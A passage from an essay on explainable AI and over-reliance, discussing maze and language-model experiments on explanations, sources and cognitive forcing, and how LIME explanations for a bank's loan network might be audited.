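Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea directly in 2023, using mazes. People saw an AI's answer about which exit a maze led to, sometimes with the route highlighted. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, because people could find the way themselves. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when the route was highlighted, because checking whether a line goes through a wall is much easier than finding the route.

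This fits the rule that a check is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. A good explanation makes checking easier. The highlights on a beer review don't make it much easier, because someone who wants to know whether the reviewer liked the beer still has to read the review.

Links to sources can make a chatbot's answers easier to check. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The study also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see inconsistencies in the model's explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining a system's uncertainty may also help, because it can draw attention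 to inconsistencies.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, which gives a company that wants satisfied customers a reason not to use them. Such measures may also make people more suspicious of good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study of language models in which several measures reduced over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

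### Trusting the explanation

Anyone who accepts an explanation she can't check is trusting the explanation as well as the answer, which is a problem for critics who hope that explanations will replace faith with understanding. A chatbot's fluent account of itself may even make O'Gieblyn's worry more serious, because users may think they know the reasons for a decision when they don't, whereas Job knew that God hadn't told him why he was suffering.

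These experiments give some support to people who defend opaque systems by their track record, and they bear out Durán and Jongsma's doubts about adding a second program to explain the first. But explanations can also be judged by their track record. LIME's formula predicts how much a lower rent would reduce the network's estimate, so the bank could rerun a thousand applications with lower rents and count how often the prediction was right. This would test whether the explanations describe the network correctly, but not whether the network's estimates for bakeries are accurate.

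An auditor with a thousand explanations may notice things that no single applicant could, such as the same postcode appearing in many of them. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi recommends roughly this use of explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she thinks they are useful for finding a system's flaws and biases, but warns that advice that only seems transparent can make people overconfident.

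The bakery owner needs something she can act on. The bank could promise in writing to approve the loan if she cuts her rent by $1,000 and nothing else changes. She could then rely on the promise without knowing whether LIME had described the network correctly, because the bank would have to keep it either way.
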